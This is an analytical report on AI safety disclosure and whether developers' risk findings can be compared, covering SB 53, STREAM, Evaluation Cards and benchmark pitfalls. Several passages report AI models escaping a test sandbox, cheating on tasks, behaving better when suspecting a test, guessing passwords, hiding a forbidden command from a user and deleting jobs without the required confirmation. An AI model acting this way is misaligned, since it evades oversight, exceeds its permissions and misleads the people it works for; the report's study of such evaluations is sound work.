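A signatory with one of the most advanced models must send the EU's AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, the company's assessment of severe risks, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company has to publish a "summarised version" only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details. The code sets general standards for testing, such as scientific rigour, but each company chooses its own tests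 and risk levels.

The code also has a standard Model Documentation Form, which shows what real standardization could look like. Developers enter the computing power used for training to the nearest order of magnitude, and the energy used in megawatt-hours. They keep the form for the AI Office and national authorities, and share parts of it with companies that build products on the model. Regulators prescribed units for these quantities, which any engineer can measure in much the same way, but not for the danger a model poses, which nobody yet knows how to measure so simply.

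New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 and also requires regular confidential reports on internal use. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement like the one California dropped. An independent auditor can check whether a company followed its framework and reported its results accurately. Such audits would address the main weakness of safety data sheets and app privacy labels, but companies' figures would still not be comparable if they measured different things.

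According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most ambitious state bills have failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice have become law. Summaries that can be compared across companies would probably require companies to do something new, so a bill mandating them would probably be harder to pass.

### A common questionnaire and a plan for labels

The closest thing to an international reporting form is a questionnaire from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD uses it to monitor the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, companies anywhere have been able to answer the same questions on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers online.

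The first 20 organizations to answer, in April 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese firms such as NTT and NEC, but not Meta or xAI. The questions cover an organization's practices, not the measured risks of a particular model, and companies answer mostly in their own words. Readers can find each company's answer to the same question more easily than with system cards, but they usually have to compare two paragraphs of prose. Nobody outside the company checks whether the answers are true.

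In July 2024, Singapore announced a plan that sounded more like a drug facts box. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government would develop safety guidelines for companies that make generative AI models and apps. Companies would tell users how their apps work, what data they use, the results of safety tests and the risks that remain. Teo compared the idea to the labels on medicines and household appliances.

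Since then, Singapore seems to have concentrated on the tests that such a label would need. Its later starter kit for testing apps based on language models covers risks such as made-up answers and leaks of personal data. No standard consumer label appears to have followed. Developing the tests first makes sense, because results on a label can't be compared without agreed tests. The starter kit is for ordinary apps, such as customer service chatbots, which are much easier to test than a model's ability to help with a weapon.

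### Have developers met California's duties?

The most systematic evidence concerns the safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive versions, drawn from the public frameworks of 12 developers, and checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account.

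Companies had published accounts of the changes for eight of the pairs, which had 392 material changes in total. The accounts did not mention 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they named the general area but not the particular commitment or the direction of the change. Readers could identify only the remaining 36% from the accounts. Descriptions were missing or incomplete for 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

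OpenAI's first framework included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version made this optional, and the company did not mention the change in its 12-item list of changes. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as substantially accelerating AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The revised version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no reference value, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

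SB 53 does not seem to have helped so far. The share of missing or incomplete changes was 60% in the pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed afterwards, though there were too few pairs to show any effect of the law. The law requires developers only to justify changes, not to list them. Anthropic does list changes in its compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

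Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding and settled the disputed cases himself. No other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Other models' coding agreed fairly well on what had changed, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

The study did not cover system cards, so it does not show whether companies have summarized the four required topics well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) provides some evidence on one of them, the role of outside evaluators. It reports that system cards often mention these evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. A developer could probably satisfy the law this way, because it asks only for the "extent" of the evaluators' involvement.

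Companies' responses to a related California law, AB 2013, are not encouraging either. The law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Anthropic tried to cover all the requirements, while Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Of the two, only Anthropic's summary would help a reader much.

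A dispute over SB 53 shows how much depends on a company's own wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The company had explained its interpretation in the model's safety report. A company that writes its own standard can also clarify it in the report meant to show compliance, which leaves outsiders little basis for objecting.

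California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive and that its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" have left the full extent of the risk unknown (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that every major developer faces the same problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

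Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a case based on consumer protection and public nuisance law, not on the reporting duties in SB 53. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could cost it far more than a $1 million penalty. General laws against deception may therefore do more than SB 53 to make companies careful about what they publish. They could also lead companies to publish less detail, since vague statements are harder to prove false.

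The rules may soon become stricter. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law could also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Whether such standards would lead to comparable summaries depends on whether they specify how to test a model, not only which subjects a company must address.

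## Can AI developers' risk findings be put into a comparable form?

Some of AI developers' risk findings could be put into a comparable form if one independent tester ran the same tests on every company's models. Most findings that developers publish today are not comparable because each company chooses its own tests and defines its own levels of danger. Even a good table would show what models can do, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from that.

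### Six conditions for a comparable figure

A shopper can compare the salt in two tins of soup because food labels meet six conditions. A drug facts box also meets them when it compares a drug with a placebo. The table shows how far these conditions hold for the severe risks of AI models.

| Condition | Salt on a food label | Drug and placebo in a drug facts box | Severe risks of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
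| An outcome that people can count | Milligrams of sodium | Patients who had a stroke | Nobody can count catastrophes per model, so tests of ability stand in for them |
| One measuring procedure | Standard laboratory methods | Both groups take part in the same trial | Each developer picks its tests and settings |
| A reference value | The Daily Value | The placebo rate | Sometimes an expert's score, often the company's previous model |
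| A product that stays fixed | The same recipe in every tin | The same dose in every pill | New versions and safeguards every few weeks |
| A check on the seller | Inspectors analyse packages | FDA reviewers examine the trial data | Some outside testing, mostly by invitation |
| Results that can be published | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but some details could help attackers |

The less successful formats each failed to meet at least one condition. For example, chemical suppliers have no single procedure for judging a hazard, and few people check the privacy labels on apps.

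The hardest condition for AI developers to meet is reporting an outcome that people can count. Developers rely on capability evaluations, such as a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a virology experiment. These resemble the surrogate outcomes in drug trials, such as cholesterol levels. Doctors know roughly how cholesterol relates to heart attacks because they have followed patients for decades. There is no similar record of biological attacks from which to estimate how a 10-point rise in a virology score affects the risk to the public.

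The nearest equivalent of a drug trial is a human uplift study. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary tools, such as internet search, and compare how well they do a task. The results fit in two columns, like those in a drug facts box. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Anthropic ran such a trial for its Claude 4 models, on acquiring and planning the use of biological weapons. But that trial measured how well people did an exercise, and a good plan on paper may fail in a laboratory.

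Developers can count some kinds of bad behaviour directly. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model during testing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These absolute rates from one test are much more useful than a relative claim such as "half as many flags as the previous model".

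The rates are still hard to apply outside the test. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping, which is rarely true of ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement from 21% to 3.1% may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the salt in food.

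### Which product did the tester test?

A tin of soup is the same product in the laboratory and in the shop, but an AI model can be released in more than one form. Anthropic's newest flagship, from November 2026, comes in two versions, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos, which they can use for security or biomedical research.

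Fable's safeguards also change which model a customer is using. When they block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. A test of "Fable 5.2" on a dangerous biology question could therefore end up measuring Opus 5.

A safeguard can also reduce a score to zero. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, on tasks that involved breaking into computers remotely, and it completed 95% of them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in one of the access tiers that OpenAI offers to security teams, refused every task. Astra's zero accurately describes what those customers could get it to do, but it would be badly misleading about what Astra could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

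Early testing can also mean that findings describe a different version of a model from the one released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. This will probably keep happening, because outside testers need early access if their findings are to affect the release.

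A summary could handle most of this by stating the exact version and giving two scores for each test, one with the released safeguards and one without. The score without safeguards would matter more for a model that someone might steal or that its developer lets anyone download.

### Three flagship models in one table

The table below shows three companies' verdicts on their own models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 date from November 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025. Google has since released newer models, but researchers have examined the 2.5 Pro report in detail.

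| Model | Chemical and biological risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | "High": could help a novice make a known weapon | "Critical": can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Below CB-2: cannot stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws |
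| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | Below the threshold: cannot greatly help a poorly resourced actor cause mass casualties | Below the thresholds, but past an early-warning mark for one of them |

No two cells in either column are comparable, though some come closer than others. OpenAI's "High" for biology is worded similarly to Anthropic's lower level, CB-1. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines "High" as giving similar help to a similar person, compared with the tools available in 2021. A reader could reasonably conclude that both companies think their models have reached this level.

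But each company reaches these verdicts by judging the results of its own tests, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would have given Astra the same grade. Anthropic said in September that it held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz reports that the company published results from a trial with teams of experts but did not state a figure that would have triggered CB-2. Without such a figure, two competent reviewers could look at the same results and disagree.

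The entries in the cyber column are even less comparable because they are of different kinds. OpenAI gives a grade, and the table takes its plain description of "Critical" from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 give no such grade, so the table uses a test score instead. The 89.6% is the score on a test Anthropic calls CVE Rediscovery, in which a model tries to find flaws that others have already published.

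In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 32% of the flaws in a new test of attacks on websites. This score can't be compared directly with Claude's 89.6%, because the tests used different software and different flaws, and one is probably much harder. Descriptions of some of the published flaws may also have been in the models' training data.

Results from real software are hard to compare too. Both companies have used their models to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, classified as high severity. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. These flaws can be counted, but Mozilla fixes each one, so the next model has fewer left to find. The engineer said that every round of scanning had left "fewer, subtler bugs". A model that finds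 50 flaws after several others have searched may be better than one that found 100 at the start.

The best candidate for a comparable figure is ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reports scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for its predecessor, and Anthropic included the same test in its model card for Mythos 5.1. It is progress that two rivals use the same test, but their scores are comparable only if both companies used the same version, tools, time limit and rules on safeguards.

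### How one virology test gave two answers

Such details can matter more than the difference between models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, created the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59%. An earlier model, o1, had also scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology.

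OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct statement and gets no credit for an incomplete set. When SecureBio tested o3 and o1 in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, meaning that both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure.

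Questions that ask for the single right answer are much easier than questions that ask for every right answer. With five statements to choose from, someone who guesses has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the single right answer but only a 1 in 31 chance of picking exactly the right set. If one company had tested a model as good as o1 in the easier format and another had tested o3 in the harder one, readers would have seen scores of 59% and 44% and ranked the weaker model first.

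OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. The questions also came from an early version of the test. So OpenAI made an ordinary choice while working with an unfinished test and was not trying to hide o3's abilities. But a developer could easily repeat the mistake on purpose to make a model look less capable.

A developer's prompts can affect a score as much as the format does. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did too little elicitation, or that safeguards got in the way. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often can't tell which from the report. This is a serious weakness in safety tests, because a company that makes little effort gets a more reassuring result.

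Using a single test procedure for every model also conflicts with elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look incompetent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments and their AI institutes, addresses this in its joint guidance, *Best Practice*. The guidance recommends always scoring answers the same way for every model, but accepts that prompts and settings may need to differ.

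This is sensible, but the comparison then depends on how hard the testers worked on each model. One remedy would be to standardize the effort, for example by giving every model the same number of hours of expert prompting and the same computing budget, and to publish those amounts. An outside tester would probably still get less out of a model than its developer could, because companies know their own models best.

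### Three time horizons for one model

A single scoring decision can greatly change a result, even when the tester, model and tasks are the same. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in a task instead of solving it. Depending on how METR scored these attempts, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

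The lowest figure must come from counting cheating as failure, and the highest from counting it as success. The middle figure presumably comes from leaving those attempts out. Each choice is defensible. An employer who wants the work done would treat cheating as failure, but someone worried about a model evading its controls might be more alarmed by a model that cheats successfully than by one that fails without cheating.

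The largest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is more than 20 times the smallest. If a rival had a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could be far behind or far ahead, depending on the figure used. METR helped readers by publishing all three, but a summary with room for only one result would need a rule about cheating that applied to every model, and someone would have to set that rule before seeing which companies it favoured.

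### Scores need a human to compare them with

The most useful reference value for a dangerous ability is usually a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better, but not how it compared with people.

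Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Those results are much more worrying than "somewhat better than the last version". Google still judged that the model had not reached its threshold. That may have been right, because written tests don't measure the hands-on skill needed to make a weapon.

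The added baselines were not perfect. On the virology test, Gemini picked one answer from a list, while the experts had done a harder version. SecureBio found that virologists averaged about 22% on that version, even on questions in their own specialties. o3 scored 44% on the harder version, twice the experts' average, and 59% on the easier one. Comparing the 59% with the experts' 22% would make o3's score look almost three times as high as theirs.

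A human baseline needs its own procedure, because "experts" could be professors or graduate students, and they could have ten minutes or a day, with or without the internet. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have claimed a score "above human average" without clearly defining which humans. It would be simpler if the creator of a test measured the baseline once and every developer used it, as food companies all use the FDA's Daily Values.

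Readers also need to know how precise a score is. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the same group of institutes, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87% may not be better. Many tests of dangerous knowledge are shorter. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. A score of 70% on a test of that length would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

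### A checklist for what developers disclose

Differences between tests would do less harm if readers could see them. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to make them visible. It is a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups, with a three-page template. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks.

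| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
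| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether anyone disagreed with it |

At most 23 criteria apply to a typical test, because some are only for certain kinds of test. Three are for tests that people grade, another three are for tests that software grades, and there are separate criteria for tests with and without a human baseline.

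Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each criterion, they recorded the best result among the three. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any.

Reports on individual tests scored much lower than this combined record. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things, so each could have improved its report by including what the others did. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

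The seven unmet criteria are more of a problem. No developer published a sample question from any of the tests, fully described its elicitation, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. A sample question should be easy to provide, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary, and would show readers whether Anthropic's 33 questions asked for simple facts or complicated planning. Specifying in advance what would change a conclusion is harder, because the company might then have to act on it.

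The audit has some limits. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that applying it took some subjective judgement. To reduce that subjectivity, two of them assessed most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they let the companies challenge the results. Newer reports may do better, since the audited ones predate the standard. The audited reports were also among the most detailed available, and the researchers left out some other companies whose reports contained too little to assess.

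A perfect score would not make two results comparable, because STREAM covers the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for describing a poor test in detail, and two developers could meet every criterion with completely different tests. But if the o3 report had met the criteria, readers would have known why its 59% should not be compared with another company's 44%, instead of having to guess.

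### An audit of 100,000 test results

Other researchers have proposed similar documents. McCaslin and colleagues' Audit Cards cover the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the testers' computing resources and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Eval Factsheets use a questionnaire about who made a test, what it covers and how it works. Both require people to fill in another form, which busy developers often don't do.

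*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers published results from companies, researchers and public leaderboards and puts them into one format. In June 2026, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It traces which benchmark, and which part of it, each score came from. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version.

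An Evaluation Card then shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with others. Readers can choose a detailed view or a plain-language summary, which has fixed entries for what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. When the settings are missing, the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The card gives no grades. It is one of the few AI formats with fixed wording, and it shows readers where information is missing.

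The researchers used the cards to audit the public record. Their three main percentages have different denominators, which are easy to mix up.

| Finding | What the researchers counted | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% lack information needed to rerun the test | Each combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring it | 48,698 of 50,461 |
| 98.2% have a result from only one party | Each pair of a model and a benchmark | About 48,970 of 49,865 |
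| 51.9% have scores that differ by more than 5% | Each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method that several organizations reported | 94 of 181 |

At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of results. The most common gaps were the maximum length of an answer, missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, missing from 93.9%. Some of these may not be real omissions, because a few developers don't let anyone set the temperature on their newer models, and software that collects results can miss details that appear elsewhere. Even then, settings that are hard to find don't much help someone trying to check a score.

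Developers filled in fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, outsiders filled in 16.6% of these settings on average, compared with 0.0% for developers.

The only result for a pair often came from an outside organization, such as a leaderboard, so the 98.2% does not mean that developers test nearly all models themselves. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety is encouraging, but it covers only tests with public results. A company's private tests of what a model knows about weapons are much less likely to appear in such a collection, and nobody else can run them.

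Agreement between testers can be checked only for the 1.8% of pairs, about 900, that have results from several parties. Scores diverged by more than 5% in only 7.2% of these pairs, but in 51.9% of the 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same measure. The first rate is probably lower because many of the 900 pairs had results on different measures, which could not be compared. The 51.9% figure is therefore more relevant to how often two testers get the same answer to the same question.

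The figure of one half probably overstates the disagreement a little, because Reuel and colleagues used the same 5% threshold for every test and did not allow for chance. On a test with 100 questions, two honest testers could easily differ by 5 points. The sample of 181 is also tiny, and it comes from a collection of 50,461 which leans towards the most advanced models and English-language tests. Even so, half is too many for a reader to take a single reported score on trust.

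### Why a comparable form is feasible for some risks

Most of these failures come from a lack of coordination and can be fixed. Nothing about AI prevents two companies from using the same version of a test, reporting the same expert baseline or stating how many times they ran it. Reed and colleagues found that some companies already do each of these things.

Developers also use shared tests from outside their companies. All three reports from 2025 included a version of SecureBio's virology test. Anthropic was still using it in June 2026 for its CB-1 judgement on Mythos 5, and credited an outside group, CAIS, with a contribution. When SecureBio tested models from several developers under its own rules, the scores met most of the conditions for comparison: one procedure, a human baseline, a tester that does not sell models, and results that anyone can read. SecureBio could do this without publishing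 the questions.

The same outside organizations often test rival companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR both tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists sections on the UK institute's evaluations in its contents. If an institute ran one fixed set of tests on every flagship model and published the scores in one table, companies would no longer choose their own measures. Each company now decides how to present an outside tester's findings in its own card, and testers depend on the companies for access.

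Governments have begun to agree on testing methods. The AAIMES Network, which includes the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and five other countries, has issued joint guidance. It recommends that testers disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. The network also points to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models.

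The guidance covers only tests that software can grade automatically, which are part of what a summary of severe risks would need. It leaves out human uplift studies, tests of safeguards, and tests of what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave, and it refers testers of AI agents to other guides. The omitted tests may matter most for severe harm, and they are also the hardest to repeat consistently.

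Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because readers of a summary need the scores and not the test questions. Testers have good reasons to withhold methods for getting past safeguards and questions about weapons. They also withhold ordinary questions, because companies might train later models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. When reviewers need withheld details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

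The other argument for feasibility is that a format does not have to cover every risk. The FDA rejected drug facts boxes partly because one format could not suit all drugs, but each box covers a single use. STREAM covers one kind of test for one kind of risk, and McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. A form for biology could use virologists' performance as its reference value, and one for cybersecurity could use that of professional hackers. Neither form would have to wait until researchers agree on how to measure the risk that a model evades human control.

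Cybersecurity also offers a model for describing flaws consistently. Security researchers give each known software flaw a public identifier, called a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same one. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by employees of the software company Red Hat, proposes similar identifiers for safety hazards in AI systems. These would let a customer see whether two companies had fixed the same known weakness, but would not help with undiscovered ones.

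The strongest objection is that tests become outdated as models improve. If Mythos 5.2 already rediscovers 89.6% of the flaws in a test, the next few models will have little room to improve, and someone will have to replace the test. Scores on the new test can't be compared directly with old ones, as happened when Nutri-Score changed its formula. Testers can make them comparable by running a few older models on the new test, but this takes money and continued access to models that companies may want to retire. A nutrition label can keep listing sodium, but a summary of AI risks would need a body with the authority to revise it, perhaps every year.

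Companies could also game a fixed set of tests, and the AAIMES Network warns that rigid formats can encourage this. For example, a company could train a model to do badly on a well-known biology test without making it less dangerous in other ways. Private questions that change regularly would make gaming harder, but outsiders would have to trust the testers, which is a reason to have more than one tester.

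Even if the companies used the same tests, their verdicts would not be comparable. "High", "Critical" and "below CB-2" combine test results with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, so OpenAI and Anthropic could reach different verdicts from identical scores. An official scale, like the EU's classifications of chemicals, would require governments to agree on how much help with a weapon is too much, which they have not yet done.

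## What would a one-page summary of AI risk leave out, and who could use it?

A one-page summary of AI risk would leave out most of the reasoning behind a company's conclusion and most of the objections to it, though a better design could keep some of both. Regulators, journalists and business customers could use such a page, but most people exposed to a catastrophe could not act on it the way a shopper acts on a food label.

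### What lay behind "very low"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it rated the model's alignment risk as very low. The rating covers only the risk that a model acts against the company's intentions in ways that substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems and that can hide what they do.

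In the system card, Anthropic argued for the rating mainly by comparing Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and its behaviour did not appear more worrying, so Anthropic concluded that the risk had not increased.

The largest test of behaviour was an automated audit. In about 3,200 sessions, one AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the results on several dozen scales. Opus 5 did better than Anthropic's other recent models on most scales. Anthropic cautions that the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores therefore cannot establish by themselves that the risk is "very low".

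Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. An early version guessed common passwords after losing access to a service. A later one used a forbidden command to read a website and did not tell the user. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it had some awareness that this was deceptive. The company did not consider such acts a significant risk because the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

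Opus 5 may also have behaved better when it suspected a test. It voiced such suspicions less often than earlier models, but Anthropic does not know why. The company asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found that it omitted how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to study both problems.

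A box would reduce all of this to "very low." NeuralTrust, an AI security company, put "Alignment risk: very low" at the top of its summary for businesses. A customer could easily take that to mean the model reliably follows instructions. In one audit session, Opus 5 deleted 120 jobs, although it had been told to get the user's explicit confirmation first. That could be a serious problem for a business, but the rating doesn't cover that kind of harm.

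### One rating for a rising risk

Anthropic has used the phrase since at least October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had in use that summer. The table shows how the rating and its qualifications have changed.

| Date | Author | Model | Rating | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low | "Not fully negligible" |
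| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | "Not negligible" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low | Higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Very low | Higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low | Reflects greater uncertainty after recent incidents |

A box that gave only the rating would not have changed from October 2025 to July 2026, although Anthropic thought the risk had risen.

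The company then raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, and Anthropic has acknowledged its first search for such cases missed one.

Yet Anthropic wrote in the August report that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised the rating because it was less sure of its conclusion.

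The ratings for Opus 5 ("very low") and Opus 5.5 ("low") differ largely because Anthropic issued the first before its reassessment and the second after it. The August report covers all of the company's models, so the same doubts presumably apply to Opus 5. Anyone comparing boxes for the two models would probably conclude that the newer one was more dangerous.

A summary can also be wrong. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had rated the alignment risk "low" when the detailed section rated it "very low". Anyone with the full card could spot the mismatch, but a reader with only the summary could not.

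Neither rating comes with a number. In European medicine leaflets, "very rare" means that a side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. The alignment risk section of the Opus 5 card gives no such range, so readers cannot tell whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Anthropic may have good reason not to give a figure it cannot support, but without figures, two companies could use the same phrase for very different risks.

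### What a better box could keep

A one-page summary would lose most by leaving out the reasoning behind a rating. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about sabotage with a series of numbered claims. The first is about what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and the second is about the results of the alignment tests. The more claims a conclusion needs, the weaker it can be. If it needs four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

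A one-page summary has room for the main claims and a line on the evidence for each. For Opus 5, the most important line would be "no more capable overall than Fable 5, and no more worrying in tests". Readers would then know that Opus 5's rating depends on an earlier one. To judge whether the tests were good enough, they would still need the full report and some expertise.

Disagreement is easier to include in a one-page summary. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns a different risk, that AI might automate research and development. Anthropic had rated this risk very low in February, and METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that rating.

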